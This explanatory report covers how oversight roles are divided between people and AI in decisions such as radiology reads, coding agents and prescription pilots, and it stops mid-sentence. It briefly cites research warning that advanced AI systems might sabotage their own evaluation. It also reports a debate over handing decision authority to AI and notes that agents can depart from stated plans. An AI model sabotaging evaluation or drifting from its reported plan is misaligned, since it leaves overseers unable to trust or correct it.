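# Human oversight roles in AI-assisted decisions: who advises, who acts, who checks and who is responsible

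## Who proposes, who decides and who checks

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people directing, checking and correcting an AI system that takes part in a decision. Such systems now help to approve loans, allocate shifts, screen job applicants and diagnose patients. A person is usually still involved, but their role varies a great deal. A doctor may treat the AI's output as one opinion to weigh, while a bank clerk may only pass on the system's answer. Arguments about oversight are mostly about what role the person should have and who is responsible when the result is bad.

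### Four jobs in one decision

A decision involves up to four jobs: proposing an answer, deciding whether to adopt it, carrying it out and checking the work. One person often does all four, but hospitals divided them up long before AI arrived. In head CT, for example, a scanner builds cross-sectional pictures of the head from X-rays, and a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, searches them for bleeding inside the skull. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at an emergency hospital in Stockholm. The radiologist on call, typically a trainee, reads the scan and reports on it, and a board-certified radiologist reads it again within a few days. The first reader therefore proposes and decides, the treating doctors act on the report, and the second reader checks.

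The check is worth having. Among 3,902 patients scanned in the last five months of 2022, 176 had a bleed. The first readers missed 24 and the second readers missed eight. The researchers then ran three commercial AI programs over the same scans. The best, made by Aidoc, missed 17 bleeds, but it found 17 of the 24 that the first readers had missed and six of the eight that both readers had missed. The other two programs each missed more than 60. The true number of misses may be higher for readers and programs alike, because the researchers re-examined only the scans on which at least one reader or program had suspected a bleed.

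A hospital would have to choose which of several plausible jobs to give a program with Aidoc's figures. Most of the options fit one of three arrangements.

In the **advisor arrangement**, the AI recommends and a person decides. For example, a program marks a bright patch on a medical image as a possible bleed. The radiologist looks at the patch and everything else, then writes the report. A radiologist who disagrees can override the program, that is, replace its output with a different decision.

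In the **assistant arrangement**, the AI carries out delegated work within limits a person has set, and the person answers for the result. For example, triage software analyses scans and alerts a list of clinicians when one looks urgent, without anyone approving each alert first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a device class for such software in 2018, on an application from the company Viz.ai. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) sets the limits. The software may not mark a spot on the image or remove a scan from the reading queue, and every patient's scan still gets the ordinary reading. The software therefore decides only which scans a clinician hears about early, and a radiologist still decides whether, for example, there is a bleed. The risks the FDA lists include that an alert for one patient delays the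 reading of other patients' scans, and that clinicians use the alert as a diagnosis, which would turn the assistant into an advisor without anyone having chosen that.

In the **validator arrangement**, one party produces a decision or piece of work and the other checks it. The AI might draft a complete report, which a radiologist compares with the images before releasing it. The AI can also be the checker. In the study *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, a program re-analysed head scans from 2019 whose reports had recorded no bleeding. Where the program found a bleed, a neuroradiologist reviewed the case and had final authority, meaning the right to settle a decision so that nobody else in the process can change it.

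| Arrangement | Proposes | Decides | Carries out | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | AI marks a possible bleed | Radiologist | Radiologist issues the report | A second radiologist, if the hospital has one |
| Assistant | AI picks out an urgent scan | AI, within preset limits | AI sends the alert | Radiologist, by reading every scan anyway |
| Validator (a person checks) | AI drafts the report | AI, provisionally | Radiologist releases the report | Radiologist, before release |
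| Validator (the AI checks) | Radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist issues the report | AI rereads "clear" scans; a neuroradiologist settles disagreements |

These roles are harder to tell apart in a radiology reading room than in a table. A radiologist who receives advice and one who validates a draft may sit at the same screen and press the same button, but the first starts from the images and the second from a finished answer. One product can also have two roles at once, as an assistant that sets the order in which cases are read and an advisor on the diagnosis, so each label applies to a particular decision rather than to the software. A hospital can also leave the roles open and use deferral, a rule that sends each case to the AI or to a person, whichever is expected to do better on it.

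### Other names for the same roles

The vocabulary for these roles is not standardized. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the literature on fields such as health care, aviation and energy and found no agreed term even for human-AI interaction itself. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) identified 17 roles in 113 papers on decisions supported by language models, among them "second opinion", "judge" and "minority opinion", but found no common framework for describing such roles.

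The same words can have different meanings in different papers. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI that is an advisor, a peer collaborator, or a decision-maker under human supervision. Its advisor matches the one defined above. Its supervised decision-maker is close to the assistant arrangement, in that the AI handles routine cases, as Waymo's driverless taxis do, and people step in for the exceptions. The peer has no exact counterpart above. It has equal status with the person, and a rule combines their two opinions, for instance by adopting the more confident one. Under that rule, if a radiologist were 70 per cent sure that a scan was clear and the program were 90 per cent sure that it showed a bleed, the report would record a bleed.

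Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who use AI at work and identified three roles for it, which they call assistant, arbiter and manager. An assistant is what this report calls an advisor, because the worker keeps the final decision. A radiologist in the study described the human reader as "still the gold standard". An arbiter makes the decision and leaves a worker to explain it. A manager directs the work, or makes recommendations that staff must justify departing from. The term covers a program that sets the order in which radiologists read cases if they must defend ignoring that order to colleagues, even if nobody has formally given the program any power. In Petrin's scheme for company boards, described in *Competent but Rigid* (2023), "assisted AI" only offers suggestions while "advisory AI" shares the right to decide, which nearly reverses the everyday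 meanings of the words.

### Levels, stages and loops

An older scheme, from engineering, ranks the ways of sharing work between operator and computer on ten levels. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set it out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of the remote control of undersea vehicles. Its best-known version is in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the person afterwards, always at level 7, only on request at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level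 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

The ladder is easy to remember, which has been part of the problem. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected. Automation can increase without reducing a person's control, although a single scale implies otherwise. For example, triage software can analyse every head scan without help while the radiologist keeps the same control over the diagnosis.

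Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this by splitting the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The triage program has a high level for analysis and a low one for diagnosis. The stages only partly match the four jobs. Acquiring and analysing information both contribute to the proposal, and no stage is dedicated to checking, so the model alone cannot show whether a hospital has a second reader. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) instead separates who initiates a task, who oversees its execution and who has the final say.

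Levels 5 and 6 correspond to "in the loop" and "on the loop", two phrases common in policy documents. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor (2025)* defines a person in the loop as someone who gives approval and a person on the loop as someone who holds a veto. The difference matters when the person does nothing. If a radiologist is called away, the alert waits if they are in the loop but goes out if they are on the loop. An overseer is someone assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene when needed, and overseers commonly work on the loop. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons drew a similar line between a weapon that needs a human command and one whose action a human can abort.

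Many writers use the first phrase far more loosely. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), applies it to systems in which people give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions. That definition covers every arrangement in the table above. A promise to keep a human in the loop is therefore vague unless it specifies which job the human has and whether the process stops without them.

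### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" is just as ambiguous. Suppose a program rates a head scan as clear, a radiologist agrees and signs the report, and the patient is harmed by a bleed that both missed. "Who is responsible?" could mean four things, which *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Being responsible could mean having a duty. The radiologist had a duty to read the scan with care, and the hospital had duties over which software it bought and how it trained its staff. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, so in their view the program had a task but no duty. They also say that a sensible duty is clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. Asking a radiologist to double-check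 every output while doubling the number of scans per shift would fail the last two conditions. *What's my role? (2024)* adds that responsibilities can go wrong when nobody has assigned them, when two parties hold the same one, or when nobody has communicated them. For example, two readers might both leave the program's alerts unchecked because each believes the other is checking them.

It could mean who caused the harm. A harm can have several causes, and Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. Machines can meet that test, and the program's wrong rating may well do so. So may the radiologist's signature, a blurred image or a manager's decision to cut the second reading.

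A person deserves blame only if they were a cause of the outcome, could have chosen otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others can expect. Suppose nobody told a radiologist that the program performs badly on thick image slices. The radiologist might then have been unable to foresee the error and deserve no blame for relying on the program, even after signing the report.

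Legal liability is mainly the obligation to pay compensation, though it can also include punishment. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a patient who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. Under vicarious liability, however, an employer pays for an employee's wrong, so a hospital can owe compensation for a misreading to which it made no causal contribution, a possibility *What's my role?* describes in general terms.

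The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked (2022)* summarises, adds a fifth sense of responsibility, the trustworthiness of a person or organisation. The other four are enough to show that knowing who is responsible in one sense does not settle who is responsible in the others. For example, a program can cause harm without owing anything, and a hospital can owe money without deserving blame.

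### Why authority and responsibility come apart

Authority over a decision comes largely from the workflow, including what the software does by default, which button releases the report and who can reopen a case. Responsibility comes from professional rules, employment contracts and the courts. Different people shape authority and responsibility at different times, and nothing keeps the two consistent. Lee and colleagues call the result "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers still answer for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to an AI. In their study, for example, loan officers had to explain refusals that an automated system had issued.

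Control over a decision can also shift less visibly, as it does with programs that check head scans for bleeding. Each program in the Stockholm comparison ran at the alarm threshold its vendor had specified. The threshold determines how suspicious a scan must look before the program raises an alarm, and therefore which faint bleeds it flags to a busy radiologist. The radiologist who signs the report has formal authority, the right to decide, but may never have seen the threshold. Some of the real authority, effective control over what is decided, therefore lies with the vendor, who never sees the patient. Some writers conclude that duties should fall on several layers of an institution rather than on the last person to sign.

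Most of the disagreement about oversight is over how real people perform in these roles. Järlevi and colleagues calculated that a first reader paired with Aidoc's program would catch 96.0 per cent of bleeds, against 86.4 per cent for the first reader alone and 90.3 per cent for the program alone. This assumes a radiologist who accepts every correct alarm and dismisses every false one. Those who want a person to decide each case disagree with those who would let the AI act, or let a rule choose between the person and the AI, about whether people come close to that standard or sometimes make a good program's results worse.

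A radiologist might also agree with the program so regularly that having the final say means little, and the review then adds delay without a second judgement. Defenders of human review reply that developers can also use the corrections to train the next version. That works only if the corrections are right more often than the outputs they replace, and if radiologists who rely on the program keep the skill to make them. Liability to a patient whose bleed was missed could fall on the radiologist who signed off, the hospital that bought the program or the company that set its threshold.

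## The case for AI that advises and a person who decides

Li and colleagues describe the advisor arrangement as the most widely used way for people and AI to share a decision, in research and in practice. They trace its popularity to worries about risk, fairness, ethics and accountability. An AI model works with probabilities, so nobody can promise it is right about a particular patient or borrower, and in medicine, finance and law one wrong answer can do serious damage. Supporters conclude that a person should hear the advice and then make up their own mind. They argue that the person may know things the AI does not, can answer for the decision, and has the standing to make it, which a machine lacks.

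### What the person adds

A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, which would make the patch pus. Without a cough, blood becomes more likely, and so does cancer. A radiologist can learn about the cough from the patient's notes, which are unavailable to a program that sees only the image. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that access to such notes reduced the gap between radiologists' estimates and a specialist panel's verdict by 4 per cent. People may not keep this modest advantage, because newer AI models can read both the notes and the image.

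Someone also has to decide how high the probability of disease must be to justify a follow-up, which depends on how many needless follow-ups are acceptable to avoid one missed illness. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that the typical radiologist treats a false alarm as half as bad as a miss. On that view, a follow-up is worthwhile once the chance of disease passes one in three. A radiologist who thought the two errors equally bad would wait until it passed one in two. If a program gives only a probability, the doctor chooses the threshold, but if it gives a yes or no, whoever set up the program has already chosen it.

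A patient, a manager or a court can also hold a radiologist to account by asking why she dismissed a finding, and a regulator can discipline her. This gives her a reason to take care. If an AI system is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, as Porter and colleagues hold, nobody can sanction it in the same sense. A hospital can stop using the system, but the system has no licence or reputation to lose.

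In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a related point about trust when they consider how people could oversee AI systems that surpass human experts. Such systems might learn to sabotage the process by which people evaluate them. People scheme too, but institutions have long experience of deciding whom to trust and guarding against those who abuse that trust. Jain and colleagues add that people are right by definition about what they want. An AI might predict a patient's wishes well in familiar situations, but in a completely new one somebody would still have to ask the patient.

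### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how far people's authority to make decisions should extend. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believed humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Superintelligent AI means systems that far surpass human intelligence. These employees thought that once AI could demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control would become irrational or even unethical. They compared this to driving, which people would have little reason to continue once self-driving cars had proved safer.

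Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had argued in February that decisions that lives depend on should pass to AI, though society would need time to adapt. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

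Executives at other companies supported human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said the Axios report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a whole task. He opposes AI government and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. His view is mixed on tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes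 back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that more AI agency in such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of product. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

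All three executives publicly reject government by AI, and the argument from standing is strongest there. People accept a law partly because of who made it and how, so a wiser law from a machine could still lack legitimacy. The argument is weaker for driving, where nearly everyone agrees on what a good outcome is and anyone can count the crashes. Many everyday decisions fall in between. Refusing a loan is a task an AI can complete, but it is also an exercise of power over the applicant, who may want a person to hear an objection. Amodei's distinction does not settle who should decide such cases.

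### How advice changes a decision

Psychologists studied advice between people long before programs gave any. A standard framework is the judge-advisor model, which goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. One person, the judge, makes the decision, and one or more advisors offer opinions but have no power to decide. In a typical experiment the judge writes down a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. Researchers can then calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the judge moved towards the advisor:

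weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates the volume of a bleed at 20 millilitres, a program estimates 40, and the doctor settles on 25. The weight of advice is (25 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.25, so the doctor moved a quarter of the way toward the program's estimate. A weight of 0 means the doctor kept the first estimate, a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted the program's, and a negative weight means the doctor moved away from it. The formula gives no result when the program's estimate matches the doctor's first one, although the agreement may have made the doctor much more confident.

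To tell whether the judge used the advice well, we need to know how accurate each party is and whether they make the same mistakes, as well as the weight. Suppose that neither the doctor nor the program tends to guess too high or too low, that their errors are unrelated, and that the program's typical error is half the doctor's. The most accurate final estimate gives the program a weight of 0.8, so the doctor in the example should have settled on 36 millilitres. If the errors are related, because the same features of a scan mislead both, the doctor's own view improves the final estimate less. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight in this example rises to 1, and the doctor should adopt the program's figure.

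Real judges do not have these numbers and have to go by other signs. Bonaccio's *Determining the relative importance of antecedents to advice utilization during decision-making* compared four influences that earlier studies had examined separately: the advisor's expertise, confidence and intentions, and the presence of other advisors. A program usually expresses confidence as a percentage, and that percentage can change how sure the judge feels. Li and colleagues asked 270 people to predict incomes in three rounds of 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. Their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and the effect persisted in the last round. Immediate feedback on whether each answer was right reduced the effect. People who rely on advice only when they feel unsure are therefore using a feeling that the advisor has already influenced.

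### The objection that people use good advice badly

When an AI advises and a person decides, the person is meant to combine the AI's knowledge with their own. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays of past patients with the clinical notes, the output of an AI program, both or neither. The program, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients they already suspect of having the condition. The second problem is called selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for cases that were decided one way. The researchers therefore used the combined opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

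The program alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet access to it did not raise their accuracy on average. Their estimates moved 18 per cent closer to the program's, which is what a uniform weight of advice of 0.18 would produce, but the resulting gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the program when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its probability fell in the middle of the range. They also took about 4 per cent longer with it.

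Giving good advice too little weight cannot explain the losses. A reader who underuses sound new evidence still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for a second error, using a model of how readers combine evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(reader's own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the program's output is if the patient has the disease than if the patient does not. An ideal reader would have a weight of 1 for both the program's evidence (b) and their own reading (d). The best-fitting estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight and the program's about a quarter of the weight an ideal reader would give it. Suppose a reader puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the program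 supplies new evidence that should multiply those odds by nine. An ideal reader would raise the odds to 9 to 4, or 69 per cent, while a reader with the estimated weights would reach only about 34 per cent.

The second error was double counting. The radiologists treated the program's output as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray and they had already seen much of what the program detects. Suppose a faint shadow worries a radiologist, and the program puts the chance of disease at 30 per cent, which is above the usual rate. The radiologist takes this as confirmation and worries more. But if the program's figure reflects the same shadow, it adds little, and a figure as low as 30 per cent on a suspicious-looking scan may even be a reason to worry less. In 22.5 per cent of assessments, treating the output as independent led radiologists to adjust their judgment in the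 wrong direction, and in those cases access to the program made them less accurate.

People can also give advice too little weight because they overrate their own information. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found this among online participants who judged whether statements were true. They responded about as strongly as they should have to the AI's probabilities, but far too strongly to their own impressions. Interviewed for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring, who worked on both experiments, suggested that practice explains the contrast with radiologists, who learn over years of judging X-rays how far to trust their own eyes but misjudge how far to trust the program.

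The two mistakes can lead people to give the AI's advice the same weight, but they probably need different remedies. Someone who neglects the AI needs to learn how accurate it is, while someone who is overconfident needs to learn how often they are wrong. To address double counting, Moehring proposes training AI tools to concentrate on information the person is not already using.

Advice can help even people who use it badly. In the fact-checking experiment, people who had to decide every case themselves were significantly more accurate when they saw the AI's probability, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well. The radiologists had only a short introduction to CheXpert and 50 example cases, so months of daily use might have taught them more, but bonus payments for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the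 program or to an unaided radiologist, and seldom to a radiologist who sees the program's output. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since joined the cardiologist Eric Topol in calling for a clear separation between the roles of AI and radiologists, according to an announcement by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

### What an advisor should show

Defenders of the advisor arrangement can reply that a bare probability is a poor form of advice. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three alternatives in an experiment where 140 people sorted short news items into business, entertainment or politics. A "recommender" named a category and highlighted the words behind its choice. An "analyser" highlighted evidence for and against every category and marked two as plausible, without recommending either. A "devil's advocate" argued against the participant's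 first choice, even when it matched the AI's own. People could get about 80 per cent right by themselves, and each participant had an AI that was right either 90 or 65 per cent of the time.

With the better AI, the recommender led to the most accurate final answers. With the worse AI, the analyser did, although only its lead over the devil's advocate was statistically significant. People using the recommender with the worse AI made more errors on the items it got wrong than people using either of the other designs. A designer could use this result to choose one format for a whole system, but the same AI may be excellent on some cases and poor on others.

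Jain and colleagues studied cases where AI performs poorly. Their AI checked facts in sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. It was right on 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people recruited online. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only about 60 per cent of the time, and people did better. The researchers then tested which parts of the AI's work would help people check those 280 sentences.

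Without help, people judged 69.3 per cent of them correctly. Showing people search results and quotations from the web pages raised this to 73.3 per cent, and no other display improved accuracy significantly. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right about 85 per cent of the time if the AI was right, but did worse than unaided people if it was wrong. With the evidence alone, accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. When the researchers kept the AI's confident verdicts and decided the rest by a majority vote of people who saw the evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent.

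In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and they were less accurate with the fullest display than with no help.

Explanations did better in a trial with doctors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The group that saw the step-by-step argument was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group. The single diagnosis and the list raised accuracy by 5.0 and 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

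The list of five diagnoses had the worst effect when GPT-4 was wrong, although it resembles what doctors learn to do themselves. Radiologists who saw the list followed GPT-4's wrong top suggestion in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent for those who saw the step-by-step argument. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop searching for others. However, radiologists who saw only a single diagnosis resisted wrong advice about as well as those who saw the step-by-step argument.

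Part of the 12-point gain may also have come from better advice rather than better explanation. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave a single diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, though this also removed cases in which the advice could have made the most difference.

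The two studies' findings seem to conflict on whether to show an AI's reasoning, but their participants could check different things. A radiologist can compare each step of an argument with the scan. An online rater who knows little about a sentence's topic must rely mainly on the evidence. If that explains the difference, designers should show people what they can check, and revise the display as people gain experience.

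Even a well-designed AI advisor may improve people's decisions without making them better than the AI's own. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in the trial, and pooled evidence on joint performance suggests that people struggle to add accuracy to an AI that is already better than they are. Newer models make this harder still. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking task, replacing the 2024 model GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, would leave the best mix of people and AI only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Neither task gave people much information that the AI lacked, but a doctor at the bedside may well have some. Where the AI has the same information and a better record, the case for a human decider rests on answerability and standing. Both require that the person really decides, and experiments on deference to wrong or arbitrary advice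 cast doubt on that.

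## The case for AI that acts within limits a person sets

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running programs or sending messages. An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task. If it were only an advisor, a person would have to decide on every step. In the assistant arrangement, the person delegates most of those steps to the agent.

Supporters of delegation argue that approving every step wastes scarce attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes an average of about ten actions per user instruction, and sometimes more than 100, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Checking 100 actions for 15 seconds each would take 25 minutes. Claude Code's original settings required approval before every command and file change, so users could not start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's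 *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges.

Many steps are also easy to undo. Programmers keep earlier versions of their files, so they can reverse a bad edit in seconds. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined a sample of almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions were irreversible, such as emails sent to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions, and Claude made the estimates without seeing what happened afterwards. The figure supports asking a person about a few kinds of action rather than all of them.

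Supporters also think people contribute most by choosing goals. A shop owner who wants a program to track stock has to decide what should happen when a delivery is missing items. The owner has little reason to name each file, and may be worse at it than the AI agent writing the program.

### From the instruction to the result

A person who delegates work to an AI agent first sets the task and its limits. A programmer might ask an agent to add a returns page to an online shop, let it edit the shop's files, and forbid it to delete customer records. The agent then works on its own, but asks permission before any step the programmer has reserved, such as putting the new page online. The programmer can interrupt at any time, and at the end accepts the work, rejects it or sends it back.

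Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

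Users who knew their subject delegated more work with each instruction. Claude took about 12 actions after an instruction from an expert and about five after one from a novice. There was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15 per cent of novices' sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with intermediate or greater expertise. This fits the view that people add most by understanding the problem. However, an AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so it may have rated users as more expert when the work went well. The transcripts also do not record whether anyone later used the code.

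People change how they supervise AI as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this rose to over 40 per cent among users who had completed around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work that follows one user message), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters and does not require approving every action.

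The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they may seem. In about a third, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17 per cent they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that asks at the right moment saves its user from having to watch it, but it can do this only if it recognises when it is unsure.

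### How developers oversee their agents

Usage records show when people approve or interrupt, but not what they look at. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents at work at least weekly. The researchers worked at Microsoft and drew 12 of the developers from there, because developers elsewhere were often reluctant to discuss confidential work.

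Developers did much of their oversight before the agent did anything. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and agreed a plan with it. They also split large tasks into small pieces they could test separately. One developer learned not to go "completely hands-off" after an agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the same project.

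The developers rarely watched the agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the small tasks finished too quickly to make watching worthwhile. Interrupting the agent also did not always help. One developer gave the right information to an agent that had gone off course, but it did not recover, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

Most of the checking came afterwards, when developers faced a large volume of code that they had not written. They relied on four shortcuts:

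- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. An agent can depart from its plan, and someone who reads only the plan will miss that.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests cover only the situations their author thought of, so a test that buys one item at a time will not reveal that the shop charges twice for two.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of its changes, for anything that looked odd.
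- They trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects, where they were least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to work that nobody could check in full. Developers also varied their effort with the stakes. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. A defender of delegation would recommend much the same. But the evidence comes from a small group of enthusiasts doing small tasks. Agents now work for hours on large ones, so developers who take shortcuts can miss far more.

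### What scientists would keep for themselves

Programmers can often judge code by whether it works, but scientists also have to defend how they reached a result. Ai2, a research institute that develops AI models and scientific tools, interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences about where they would limit AI agents. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by Ai2 in November 2026, reports that many would gladly hand over time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures.

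The scientists in Ai2's study wanted to keep the job of verifying an agent's work. Besides checking whether an answer was correct, they wanted to know which sources the agent had left out, whether it had followed the method they asked for, and what information it had opened. For example, an agent could produce a correct table from a medical survey but read an off-limits file of participants' names to do so, and nobody could tell from the table. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that Ai2 therefore called for records of what agents do and detailed controls over the data they can reach.

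The scientists disagreed about where to set limits. One biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness if reviewers used it on other people's unpublished work. The right limit could also depend on who was delegating. An experienced scientist might save time by automating a familiar procedure that a trainee still needs to practise. Ai2 describes the interviews as exploratory, and they do not measure how common each opinion is.

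Usage records suggest that scientists already share with AI some of the work the biologist wanted to keep. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. When developing a specific research question, the scientists typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it, but when looking for a direction, they often asked it to suggest what to investigate. They followed up on its output after about a third of requests, and more often when the task demanded more expertise. The messages cannot show how often they checked an answer elsewhere, such as in the original paper.

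### Loosening the limits in stages

Limits that suit an untested system may be needlessly tight for one with a good record. Staged delegation starts with close checking and relaxes it as the record grows. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot of this kind that lets an AI system from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts one year and covers only topical treatments. The state added two other AI pilots at about the same time, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

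*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), published in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, describes the pilot's stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. After that, up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample. In the first stage, the physician can stop a wrong prescription before it reaches the patient, but in the second, the patient may already be using the cream when the physician finds the mistake.

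How much the first stage can reveal depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. Suppose each patient gets one prescription, mistakes occur independently, and the physician recognises every one. Then:

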